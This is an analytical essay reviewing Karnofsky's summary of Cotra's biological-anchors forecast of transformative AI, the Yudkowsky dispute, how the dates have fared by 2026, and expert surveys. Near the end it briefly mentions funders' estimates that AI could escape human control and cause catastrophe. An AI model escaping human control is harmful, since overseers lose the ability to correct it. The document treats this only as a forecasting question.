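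Karnofsky leaves out Carlsmith's range, though he warns that the right size could be larger or smaller. A reader would probably not guess from this that the range spans a factor of 10,000, enough to move the date by decades.

Karnofsky explains horizon length by asking how much computation an AI needs to "try" or "watch" a task once. A million tries at an hour-long task take far more computation than a million tries at a one-second task. He then gives a good example to correct the impression that the horizon is simply the length of the task. A model could learn to write essays by practising one sentence at a time, so it might never need to practise on whole essays. He also says that the technical reviewers found horizon length the most contentious part of the analysis.

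The summary's treatment of meta-learning is more misleading. Karnofsky lists it among the reasons the forecast might be too cautious, as a possible shortcut that could make training much more efficient. For Cotra, it is the most likely reason training would need so much compute. The two views are compatible because a model that learns efficiently would take little compute to teach once it existed, but the report tries to estimate the compute needed to create it. Someone who read only the summary would have little idea why Cotra takes horizons of months or years seriously, and might think she was simply overcautious.

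### One price and several curves

Karnofsky writes that training a transformative model would have cost "in the ballpark of a million trillion dollars" at the time, which is a good way to explain to a lay reader why nobody had tried. At Cotra's price for compute, that sum buys 10^35 FLOP, about three times the median for the medium-horizon anchor, so it is a fair choice for a single number.

It is one number from a very wide range. The medians of Cotra's anchors run from $100 billion to a trillion trillion dollars. At the bottom of that range, either Microsoft or Alphabet could have paid for the training run on its own, since each held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019. Karnofsky says that the report covers a broad variety of approaches and that its estimates run from aggressive to conservative, but he describes the results in years, which makes the disagreement look much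 smaller. This is reasonable for someone who only wants a date, but it gives a false impression of how well anyone understood what it would take to build transformative AI.

Karnofsky includes a chart from the report with a separate curve for each anchor, but declines to explain the curves, saying that each "represents a different angle on forecasting transformative AI". He adds that from essentially all these angles, transformative AI is quite likely this century. The angles are less independent than this suggests, because five of the six anchors use the same estimate of the brain's speed and all six use the same forecasts of prices and spending. If computation stopped getting cheaper, every curve would shift to later dates.

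The most serious omission is the weights. Karnofsky says that the report combines its approaches into one aggregate view, but not that Cotra chose the weights by judgement or that she could imagine someone reasonable choosing very different ones. If a reader accepted everything else but gave the long-horizon anchor and those requiring less compute a combined weight of 33% instead of 80%, Cotra's 46% probability by 2050 would fall to about 19% (46% × 0.33/0.8), because nearly all of it comes from these anchors.

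Karnofsky also leaves out the 10% chance that even the evolution anchor is too low. He presents that anchor as a very conservative case and notes that it still gives about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100. Cotra's worst case is that transformative AI doesn't arrive this century at all, but a reader of Karnofsky's summary could easily take 50% as the report's most pessimistic estimate. The overall probabilities he quotes do take her worst case into account.

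Karnofsky lists six extremely uncertain inputs, including model size, task type and whether trial and error can teach an AI the key tasks at all. He says the forecast deserves less trust than models of COVID-19's spread or of the climate, and admits in a footnote that intuition probably influences many of the estimates. These warnings should make a careful reader doubt the forecast, but they would not help the reader work out which numbers to doubt most.

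### From affordable to built

Cotra's model estimates when someone could pay for enough computation to train transformative AI, not when someone will build it. As Epoch AI explains, the framework treats computation as a key bottleneck and uses it as a stand-in for the second, harder question. Karnofsky drops the distinction in his conclusion, where he writes that "Bio Anchors estimates a >10% chance of transformative AI by 2036".

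Earlier in the post, though, he explains the assumption clearly. Developers would also need researchers, experiments and, above all, a way to give an AI a huge number of tries at tasks such as scientific research. Providing those tries "may turn out" to be prohibitively difficult. He also gives reasons why the model's forecast could be too late. Useful AI might bring in money for bigger training runs, for example, or someone might find a much more efficient method than brute-force training.

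Karnofsky's post includes the caveat, but not in the sentence people were most likely to quote. Cotra made the same step from affordable computation to transformative AI before Karnofsky did, when she gave a median of 2050.

Karnofsky's headline probabilities for transformative AI are more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. The last two are close to Cotra's 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The first is true but low, since a straight line between her figures for 2030 and 2050 gives about 19% for 2036, and Astral Codex Ten reports that the model reaches 10% as early as 2031. Here the summary makes transformative AI sound less imminent than the report does. This is partly justified because, as Karnofsky mentions, the report describes the model as probably too aggressive over the next few years and too conservative more than 50 years out.

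Karnofsky thought the model's forecasts were more likely to be too late than too early, and that it was "definitely" too cautious about task type. But he preferred to err on the conservative side, and he used slightly later forecasts in the series than the report did, with a 50% chance by 2060 instead of 2055 and a two-thirds chance by 2100 instead of 80%.

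## The dispute over biological anchors and how its forecast has fared

The best-known attack on biological anchors is Eliezer Yudkowsky's December 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, which consists mostly of imaginary conversations with forecasters. Yudkowsky founded the forum LessWrong and had been arguing about the arrival of AI since he was a teenager.

The first comparison is with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec estimated from the retina that the brain performs about 10^13 operations a second, and he predicted strong AI for around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach that speed. He was nearly right about the supercomputers, which reached it in 2008. Yudkowsky thinks the rest of the prediction failed because Moravec could graph only the growth of computing power. The date of strong AI also depends on how much researchers know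 about building minds and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge.

Cotra avoids one of Moravec's errors by counting the computation needed to train a model as well as to run it. Yudkowsky thinks this only repeats the mistake with a different quantity. He points out that a brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy too differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation sounds more reasonable only because we know less about how they use it.

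He also tests Cotra's allowance for better algorithms against the past. She assumes they halve the computation needed every two to three years. At that rate, he calculates, a programmer limited to the techniques of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go player, with only 8 to 16 times as much computation. He finds this absurd, because in 2006 researchers could not train networks of that kind at all. The winning entry in a 2007 round of the Netflix Prize, a machine learning contest, combined 107 separate models because nobody had a standard way to improve a single model by giving it far more computation. He expected researchers to find another method that needed less computation long before 2050.

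Finally, Yudkowsky noted that Cotra's 2020 forecast put the date at 2050, 30 years away. "Platt's law", named after the writer Charles Platt, says that AI forecasts always put strong AI 30 years away. Yudkowsky suspected that Cotra's adjustable inputs had ended up at values that gave a reasonable-sounding date.

### Karnofsky's reply

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky objects that Cotra never assumed AI would come from the methods of 2020. She argues that by the time developers can afford the brute-force route, somebody will probably have taken it or found a cheaper one. On this reading, the model gives a "soft upper bound" on when AI will arrive, and the possibility of cheaper routes, which Yudkowsky raises, is a reason to expect it sooner.

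Yudkowsky replied that the brute-force route might not work however much computation it used. He suspected that a vastly enlarged GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to that design, with decades of further innovation, would probably succeed. Karnofsky's view has held up better. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that progress has mostly followed the predicted scaling and that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected has not appeared. But this is an imperfect test of Yudkowsky's claim, because he was talking about the exact GPT design, and newer models also gain from computation they use while answering.

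In Yudkowsky's essay, an imaginary opponent asks how he can know that Cotra's estimate is too late if it carries no information. Yudkowsky concedes that there is "some justice" in this and distinguishes his two claims. He argues that the method tells us very little and, separately, that his own, different view of AI implies earlier dates.

On Platt's law, Karnofsky replies that the historical forecasts fit it only loosely, that his own median was 40 years away, and that several people he knew had drawn medians of 15 years or less from the same report. The last point shows that Cotra's model does not commit its users to one date, but if informed readers can reach both 2036 and 2060 with it, the forecast depends mostly on their own judgement. He is more persuasive about power consumption. He would take a forecast based on power seriously if AI had reliably improved as it used more power for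 useful work, and had become roughly insect-like when it used about as much power as an insect. AI has shown something like that pattern with computation.

A commenter on the reply thought the report was weakest on data, because it is unclear what datasets or training environments developers would need to train human-level AI. Another answered that a company spending $10 billion on computation could hire 2,000 professionals at $100,000 a year for five years to produce them, adding only a tenth to the cost. That would work only if developers knew what data to produce, and the first commenter worried that they might not.

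Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reviewed the exchange in February 2022. He assumed that human inventions usually come within a few factors of ten of nature's efficiency, and that computation drives progress fairly reliably. On those assumptions, he wrote that Cotra's report changed his view by more than "literally zero". LessWrong's editors later printed his review in a book of the site's best posts, as a shorter replacement for both the report and Yudkowsky's essay.

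### From "mildly surprised" to 50%

Karnofsky had conceded much of this before Yudkowsky published. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (November 2021), he wrote that the method acts as if developers will build transformative AI by brute-force trial and error, which they almost certainly won't. He expected narrow systems to prove useful first, attract money and data, and gradually take on broader work, until some combination of them could automate research. He also granted that computing power probably isn't the only major obstacle. Unlike a climate model, which tries to include every major influence on temperature, biological anchors leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter, so it cannot identify the most likely year for transformative AI.

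He thinks it can still show that some probabilities are hard to defend.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10–50% |
| 2060 | about 50% | 25–75% |
| 2100 | about two-thirds | one-third to 90% |

Cotra's model implies that by 2060 developers will be able to afford almost the largest training runs anyone could think necessary for transformative AI. They will also have had 40 years to improve algorithms, gather data and remove other obstacles. Karnofsky would therefore be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by then. On most topics he would take that to mean a probability of 60–65%, but he thinks there is a burden of proof here, so he lowers the figure to 50%.

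This adjustment divides the odds in his first estimate by between 1.5 and 1.9. It is small compared with the priors he discusses elsewhere in the series, and he gives no calculation for it. Cotra's model projects that by 2100 it will be affordable to repeat all the computation in the history of animal brains. Karnofsky would be "significantly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by then, which he translates directly into a two-thirds probability that it will. If he made the same adjustment there, he started from about 75–79%, close to the model's 78%.

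The 2036 figure is the least worked out. Karnofsky found it plausible that profitable AI products would attract investment that sped up research. But every story he had heard about such an early date depended on several uncertain things going right. The report shows that enough computation would be hard to afford by then if training needs long horizons, and 15 years might be too short to assemble the right data. So he thought the chance was at least 10% but was skeptical of estimates above 50%.

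### Whether an incomplete method can set limits

Cotra's method leaves out factors that could make AI arrive earlier or later than it estimates, so the estimate sets neither an earliest nor a latest date. An unexpected breakthrough would bring AI sooner, while tasks that AI cannot learn by trial and error would delay it, perhaps indefinitely.

The lower limits for 2060 and 2100 therefore depend on no obstacle other than a lack of computation stopping AI's progress. Karnofsky had decent reasons to think none would, since AI had kept improving with more computation and there would be decades to deal with other obstacles. These reasons come from the history of AI and from his sense of how much people can do in 40 years. The claim that computation would be plentiful by then comes from the comparison with biology.

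The upper limit for 2036 had much less support, because a model of one expensive route cannot rule out someone finding a cheap one. In his reply to Yudkowsky, Karnofsky accepts that people who expect AI soon for unrelated reasons need not change their minds because of the report. His main objection is that he has not heard strong arguments for early dates.

Karnofsky later crossed this limit himself. In December 2025, Yudkowsky (2025) attacked Open Philanthropy's record in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, and Karnofsky replied in the LessWrong thread that he now put the chance above 50% by "2031 or so". This doesn't prove that his old range was unreasonable, since new evidence can justify a new probability. But he credited Kokotajlo with having been more correct at the time.

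The talk of limits was also a change of emphasis. In the main summary, Karnofsky had called the method the best available way to get a "best guess estimate", and Cotra had described its probabilities as a rough central estimate. The narrower claim about limits is easier to defend and is the one lay readers needed.

### A trillion times more computation

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, accepted the framework but thought Cotra greatly overestimated how much computation AI would need. He called her report the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines and compared it to a climate model, a comparison Karnofsky rejects.

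In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo makes the disagreement concrete by asking what people could build with the ideas of 2020 and a trillion times more computation. (An OOM is an order of magnitude, or factor of ten.) He describes five possibilities, including a far larger version of the StarCraft player AlphaStar that learns from many games and from text.

GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train, and a trillion times that is 10^35, about three times the median for Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. Under her weights, that much compute has roughly an even chance of being enough. Someone who thinks one of Kokotajlo's projects would almost certainly work has to move the other half of the probability to amounts below 10^35, which developers can afford sooner. When Kokotajlo changed each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to what he believed, he got a median of about 2030.

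He later acknowledged that the essay did little to argue that such systems would be transformative, and that the real argument came from extending existing trends. In the 2025 thread Yudkowsky pressed him on why not admit that the intuition comes first, if the same model can produce either 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo replied that playing with the model had changed his intuitions. Both can be right. To use the spreadsheet, people have to specify which input they disagree about, and in this case it was the most important one to argue over, but they can't use the spreadsheet to determine who is right.

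### How the dates look in 2026

Cotra soon moved closer to Kokotajlo's view. In an August 2022 update, she gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. She had lowered the bar for what would count as transformative, thought short-horizon training more likely to be enough, and had seen AI advance faster than she expected. Simon and Vasco show that her original report gave a median of 2040 only under her most aggressive assumptions.

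By 2026 her forecasts were going out of date within weeks. She had joined METR, which measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that AI agents can complete half the time. In January she predicted that this would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In February METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, which it corrected to about 12 in early March after finding a bug. Days later, Cotra (2026) raised her guess to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She also gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning a company could fire all its technical staff and lose only a quarter of its speed. Around the same time, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at a little below 30%, almost double the author's earlier figure.

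Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) concludes that a median in the 2050s no longer seems plausible and that most current views run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. This conclusion reflects current opinion, since the event itself has not happened. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Yudkowsky's 2025 post, thought 2050 was still a reasonable median and put his own at about 2045. He pointed out that Cotra's definition requires AI that can speed up economic growth tenfold, a much higher bar than impressive software. Karnofsky's forecast used a looser definition, so it is more likely to be met early.

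Some people made better forecasts with simpler methods. In 2017 the philosopher Toby Ord asked eight people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for their median dates for human-level AI, and the middle of their answers was 2034. Forecasters with strong general records did much worse, predicting in 2022 that the largest training run of 2024 would cost $35 million, while Cotra had forecast $1 billion for 2025. Yudkowsky's record is hard to score because he gave few numbers, although Astral Codex Ten mentions a not entirely serious even-odds bet on 2030.

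If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s, Karnofsky's forecast of "at least 10% by 2036" will have been true but unhelpfully low, and someone who said 40% will deserve considerably more credit. His forecast of 50% by 2060 will have been a poor guide to when to expect transformative AI, though an early arrival would not refute it, because the forecast includes that possibility.

### Where the model went wrong

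The 2026 retrospective attributes the late dates mainly to underestimated progress in algorithms. Cotra and Davidson, who published a revised version of the model in 2023, expected "effective compute" (computation multiplied by how efficiently developers use it) to grow 3.6-fold a year. John Crox's 2025 review, using data from Epoch AI, put the actual rate at 10.7-fold. The forecasts for spending and chip prices were fairly close, but algorithms had improved threefold a year instead of the predicted 1.3-fold. With the corrected figures, Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030.

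More recent evidence makes the error look bigger. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which halves the computation needed every four to five months, whereas Cotra had assumed it would halve every two to three and a half years. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), chief science officer Jared Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. He also wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. That is under a quarter of what Cotra's assumptions made affordable for a single training run in 2025.

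The table shows her median requirements after six years of algorithmic progress at three different rates. The first column of 2026 figures uses the halving times she chose for each anchor.

| Anchor | FLOP needed with 2020 methods | Needed in 2026, Cotra's rates | Needed in 2026, threefold a year | Needed in 2026, sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 3 × 10^27 | 10^25 | 2 × 10^23 |
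| Short horizon | 10^31 | 2.5 × 10^30 | 10^28 | 2 × 10^26 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 4 × 10^33 | 4 × 10^31 | 6 × 10^29 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 10^37 | 10^35 | 2 × 10^33 |

At either of the faster rates of progress, a model trained with 10^26 operations has passed the lifetime anchor. Transformative AI in Cotra's sense has not arrived, so that anchor, to which she gave only 5% weight, was probably too low. At sixfold progress, the same model is within a factor of about two of the short-horizon anchor, which could be tested in the next year or so. The medium-horizon anchor still requires between 6,000 and 400,000 times as much computation. If computation itself keeps growing 3.6-fold a year, developers will reach that anchor between about 2029 and 2032.

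These dates are rough, because the rates come from existing benchmarks and nobody can measure progress on a task that no model has done. Cotra also capped the total gain from algorithms this century at a factor of 100 for the short-horizon anchor and 1,000 for the medium one. Six years of sixfold annual progress would multiply efficiency by about 47,000. Either the caps were far too low, or efficiency gains on today's benchmarks do not carry over fully to transformative tasks.

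Others besides Cotra warned readers about this input. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out how little evidence she had for it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that the model was overconfident because it treated crucial rates as fixed values instead of ranges. Yudkowsky made a similar point with his Go example in 2021, but he expected fast progress to come from a new paradigm that would make the model irrelevant. Most of it has instead come from improvements within deep learning, where Cotra's framework still applies.

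Cotra's account of what drives AI progress has held up better than her dates. AI has improved fairly smoothly with effective compute, as she expected, though algorithms supplied more of the growth than she thought. The biological part is less convincing. Alexander treats METR's task lengths as evidence about her horizon lengths, but METR measures how long a task would take a person, and a model might learn long tasks from short-horizon training. Later forecasts use other anchors. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) keeps effective compute but uses AI companies' revenue and how much AI already speeds up research to estimate how much is needed. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) relies heavily on METR's measurements. These are better evidence than comparisons with the brain, but Cotra could not have used them in 2020, when there was almost nothing to measure.

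### Planning for a 10% chance

Karnofsky's practical advice depended less on the median forecast than on the earliest plausible dates. In the comments under his reply to Yudkowsky, a reader pointed out that when the question is what to do, the burden of proof shifts to those who doubt an early date. Someone estimating a date may reasonably demand strong evidence for an early one, but preparing too early does much less harm than being caught unprepared. Karnofsky agreed, and said he often acted as though there were only 10 to 15 years left, partly because he thought he could achieve the most if that were true.

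He made the same defence in 2025. He argued that a trader can make good decisions about a stock without a full forecast of its price, and that a 10–50% chance by 2036 had seemed to him plenty to justify urgent action. He wrote that between 2016 and 2022 he spent significant time on what Open Philanthropy should do if it had ten, five or three years.

Yudkowsky thinks statements like "10% by 2036" did harm. He offers the analogy of a sinking ship where passengers are starting to listen to someone shouting about lifeboats, when a well-dressed expert announces a 10% chance that the ship will go down within a week. The analogy assumes that people would otherwise have listened. Karnofsky was mostly addressing readers who thought transformative AI was nowhere close, and for them 10% was a reason to pay attention sooner.

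The advice to take the near term seriously has therefore held up well, and it would have been sound even if AI had progressed more slowly. The 2060 median was riskier to give to lay readers. Karnofsky had sensibly made the forecast more cautious to allow for the burden of proof, but anyone who planned a career around it would have expected decades that he no longer thinks they have.

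## Expert opinion, outside review and the invitation to refute

Karnofsky's only other direct source for his dates, besides biological anchors, was a survey of AI researchers. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. The main question was when machines, without human help, would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Each person gave three estimates, such as the chance that this would happen within ten years. Grace and her colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

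The average forecast in the survey reached 50% after 45 years, in 2061. Karnofsky reads the results as about 20% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100. The last two nearly match his own forecasts, but he calls the survey "potentially not very informative" because the answers depended so much on the wording.

A smaller group of respondents was asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their average probability reached 50% only after 122 years, in 2138, much later than the date for every task, although machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. Respondents also expected the job of AI researcher to be automated in about 2104, four decades after the forecast date for machines to be better at every task.

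Karnofsky infers that the researchers "simply weren't thinking very hard about the questions". The dates 2061, 2104 and 2138 appear on Cold Takes in a footnote quoting Cotra's report. The main text and the summary table mention only "much later" estimates from slightly different questions, and few readers would guess that "much later" means 77 years. Under the second wording, the chance by 2100 is below 50%, well short of Karnofsky's two-thirds. The question about AI researchers, arguably the closest of the three to PASTA, also has a median after 2100.

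His near-term forecast is better supported. Even the people who were asked about occupations gave a 10% chance within 20 years, or by 2036. Both wordings of the question therefore support his estimate of "at least 10% by 2036", and most of his practical advice depends on that estimate.

### How the answers have moved

Grace's team has repeated the survey twice, most recently in October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes that latest round.

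| Survey | Respondents | Every task, 10% chance | Every task, 50% chance | Every occupation, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | about 700 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The median forecast for when AI could do every task barely moved in the six years to 2022, then became 13 years earlier in the next year. *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) first gave the 2022 median as 2059, which later data cleaning changed to 2060. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but researchers from the original two gave much the same answers as everyone else, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain the change.

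The gap between tasks and occupations was still 69 years. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. Respondents may have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations, or imagined employers adopting the machines, although they were told not to. Before giving a date for all occupations, they also had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have led them to give later dates. If so, the people who gave later dates would have thought harder about the question, and Karnofsky's table would feature the less considered answer.

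The answers even depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, people asked to name the year for a 50% chance put it 17 years away on average, while the answers of people asked for probabilities by fixed years implied 34 years.

According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the 2023 survey was still the latest large one at the start of 2026, when prediction markets and models based on computing power pointed to the 2030s. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a smaller panel's forecasts from April and May 2026. The panel forecast when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI that beats the top tenth of professionals at nearly all their non-physical work for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this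 before 2100 and, if it happens, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records on other questions, gave 80% and 2047.

Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century moves the experts' overall median to about 2057. The panel's view in 2026 is therefore close to the one Karnofsky published in 2021, but he now gives better than even odds that it will happen by about 2031. The comparison is rough because the definitions differ and a panel may be slow to agree that something exists.

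There are good reasons to think the panel underestimates the pace of AI progress. In an earlier round, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Researchers in the larger survey also underestimated progress in mathematics. In 2023, they expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems worthy of the top journals and 27 years to solve long-standing open problems, but AI systems have already solved major open problems.

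People who follow AI closely and volunteer forecasts tend to give earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in its 2025 survey gave a median date of 2030 for AI that beats people at every cognitive task. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. These groups are self-selected, so their agreement is weak evidence, but their recent record is better than the broader panels'.

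### What the reviewers disputed

Karnofsky could also cite outside reviews of several of the reports, written by machine learning researchers, economists and academics who study probability. Roodman's work on long-run growth had no outside review, which Karnofsky mentions only in a footnote. Yet it is the boldest economic entry in his summary table, projecting explosive growth by 2043–2065.

The reviewers disagreed with the reports on important points. For biological anchors, the biggest dispute was over how much experience an AI would need with each task. Some reviewers thought Cotra was too cautious and expected the most important tasks, perhaps all of them, to require much less training than she assumed. The economists' doubts were mostly about bottlenecks and how to interpret economic output once machines produce most of it.

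Karnofsky writes that none of the disagreements seemed to show that a report contradicted "a clear consensus of experts or literature". This is defensible as a statement about the reports. Davidson claimed only that the chance of explosive growth this century is at least 10%, and even sceptical economists can accept that figure.

It is harder to defend as a statement about the series. Karnofsky writes in the roadmap that his own claims contradict no particular expert consensus, yet he gives at least a one-in-three chance that humans stop running the world this century, usually through an economic explosion. Every economist in the long-range survey that Davidson cited thought even much milder growth unlikely, and economists seldom come closer to a consensus on long-range questions.

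AI researchers had doubts as well. Grace and colleagues asked them how likely explosive technological improvement would be within two years of machines outperforming people at everything, and the median answer was 20%. The median answer for AI becoming vastly better than people at every task in that time was 10%. Two years is short, so these answers don't contradict Karnofsky outright. But they come from the same survey he cites for his dates, and he leaves them out when he discusses it. Many researchers who agreed with him about when such AI would come did not expect the consequences that make the date so important.

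Each reviewer also saw only one report. None of the published reviews covers how the reports fit together, or the two steps after PASTA that Karnofsky gives at least even odds.

### A subject without experts

Karnofsky's main answer to anyone who wants a consensus is that nobody is in a position to form one. Forecasting transformative AI takes some knowledge of machine learning, neuroscience, growth economics, probability and history, and no job or degree combines them. He is not sure the subject would suit a university department. He compares it to predicting election results, which differs from what most political scientists do, or to trading shares, which differs from academic economics.

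He particularly warns against leaving the question to AI researchers. He thinks that would be like relying on solar energy or oil companies to forecast climate change, since they know part of the subject but forecasting is a separate skill. The warning is reasonable, but recent evidence counts somewhat against it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, but someone who expected their six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done well.

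Karnofsky then considers a sceptic who thinks the discussion of these ideas is small, homogeneous and insular, and who wants to wait until hundreds of experts have debated them. He agrees with the description but gives three reasons not to wait.

Karnofsky gives three reasons for taking the hypothesis seriously before it has expert backing. First, waiting could use up time needed to prepare. Early in 2020, people who looked at the growth in COVID-19 cases could see an emergency coming before it felt like one, and each week of preparation was valuable. He thinks transformative AI could be a slower version of this with higher stakes. Second, he cites Cunningham's Law, the internet saying that the best way to get the right answer is to post a wrong one. People who could make devastating objections, if any exist, may be ignoring the subject, and he thinks the surest way to get their attention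 is to make the hypothesis famous. Third, someone who dismisses every idea that lacks expert backing will never be early to an important one. He would accept "some risk of self-delusion and insularity" to avoid that.

The argument from time has held up best. Anyone who decided in 2021 to wait for a consensus would still be waiting, because serious forecasters now give dates for transformative AI from 2027 to the second half of the century. Cunningham's Law is less convincing here because it works when somebody already knows the answer and can correct a mistake in a minute or two. Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, and a proper rebuttal of the series would take weeks. Fame also attracts supporters, who may arrive faster than critics because they have more reason to stay.

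### Why sceptics may not reply

Philip Trammell, an economist who has also written about AI and growth, described this last problem in the blog post *But Have They Engaged with the Arguments?*, which Karnofsky links to when he imagines experts who find the subject too silly to discuss.

Trammell considers a claim that rests on a long series of loose inferences, each of which seems plausible. Suppose there are ten, and one in ten of the readers who reach each step rejects it. Only about 35% accept the conclusion (0.9^10). But whichever step a sceptic rejects, nine in ten of the people who have considered it think she is wrong. The sceptics leave, and the believers go on discussing the argument with one another. The believers can then honestly report that nearly everyone who knows the subject agrees with them and that every objection has a good reply. Trammell concludes that when many people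 decline to engage with an argument, that is some evidence against it.

Readers who give up on the argument provide useful evidence against it if they studied four steps and rejected the fifth, but very little if they stopped at the title because it sounded like science fiction. Trammell's point also applies to true conclusions that rest on long arguments, but it describes a real weakness in how Open Philanthropy tested its beliefs. Reviewers who each examined one step could all have been fairly satisfied even if most of them would have rejected the whole argument.

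In 2023 a critic who had read drafts of the series while a research scholar at Oxford published an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum about its "wild" and "wacky" claims. The main complaint was that Karnofsky gives no test for the most important century that is independent of his story about this one. He explains the phrase partly by describing the transition he expects. Without an independent test, nobody can compare two centuries, so nobody can show that he has picked the wrong one. The critic also noted that the series opens by saying this "could" be the most important century and gives a probability only later.

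The critic thought the style made this worse. Vivid details such as digital people and galactic settlement make the story more convincing, although each additional claim makes the whole less probable. Warning readers that a thesis will sound crazy is a familiar way to make them less skeptical. Refuting a vague argument requires first making it precise, which is so much work that most people don't bother. Believers can then mistake the silence for a lack of good objections.

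Several people defended Karnofsky in the comments. One pointed out that the essay had misapplied his phrase "as much rigor as possible", which described how he examines strange ideas, not how he wrote the posts. The critic replied that readers are told both that Karnofsky has thought about this rigorously and that they should forgive any vagueness because these are only blog posts. Another commenter wanted the critic to build the strongest version of the hypothesis and refute that. A third thought Karnofsky should supply the evidence instead, since moving from a prior of 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 5 takes a Bayes factor of 2.5 million. That overstates his task, because he argues for a prior nearer 1 in 1,000, which would still require a factor of about 250.

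The essay's criticism is right about the title and about the steps that follow the arrival of PASTA, where the series is vaguest. It applies much less to the forecasts, because Karnofsky gave years and probabilities for them, and critics easily found specific points to dispute.

### Whether the scrutiny came

Most of the criticism focused on biological anchors, the part that was easiest to criticise. Yudkowsky, Alexander and others were arguing over it in detail within months of the series. Economists have since studied AI and growth much more closely, though usually without referring to Karnofsky. The later steps of the argument, from automated research to a settled galaxy, drew far less attention. One commenter on the 2023 essay was surprised that a text so many newcomers were reading had received so little scrutiny.

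Karnofsky hoped critics would find any fatal flaw in his hypothesis. Kokotajlo argued that Karnofsky's dates were too late, and this criticism has proved the most accurate.

Two funders offered prizes to attract more criticism. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that changed its views on AI. Nick Beckstead, who had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, ran the fund. The fund estimated a 20% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2043, and a 15% chance that such AI, if it arrived by 2070, would cause a catastrophe by escaping human control. The largest prizes were for big changes to these estimates in either direction. FTX collapsed in November, about six weeks before the deadline. The fund's staff resigned, and the fund never awarded the prizes.

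Open Philanthropy took up the idea in 2023 with its AI Worldviews Contest, which had similar questions and $225,000 in prizes. All six winning essays gave reasons to be less alarmed. One of the two $50,000 first prizes went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. If investors expected either great wealth or extinction, they would have less reason to save, and real interest rates would be much higher. The other went to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution gives no reason to expect AI's abilities to leap suddenly beyond its developers' control. The four smaller prizes went to essays on the likelihood of catastrophe.

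Open Philanthropy was evidently willing to pay people who disagreed with it, but it is less clear whether they changed its mind. When it announced the winners, it gave no revised probabilities and warned that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays.

It also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a 2022 tournament, whose results it called the best recent challenge to its views on AI. Superforecasters and AI specialists spent months trying to persuade each other about the risk of human extinction. The superforecasters gave much lower estimates of the risk from AI than the specialists did, and hardly anyone changed their mind. AI has since progressed faster than the superforecasters predicted, which is a reason to discount their dates, but their low estimates of the danger remain untested.

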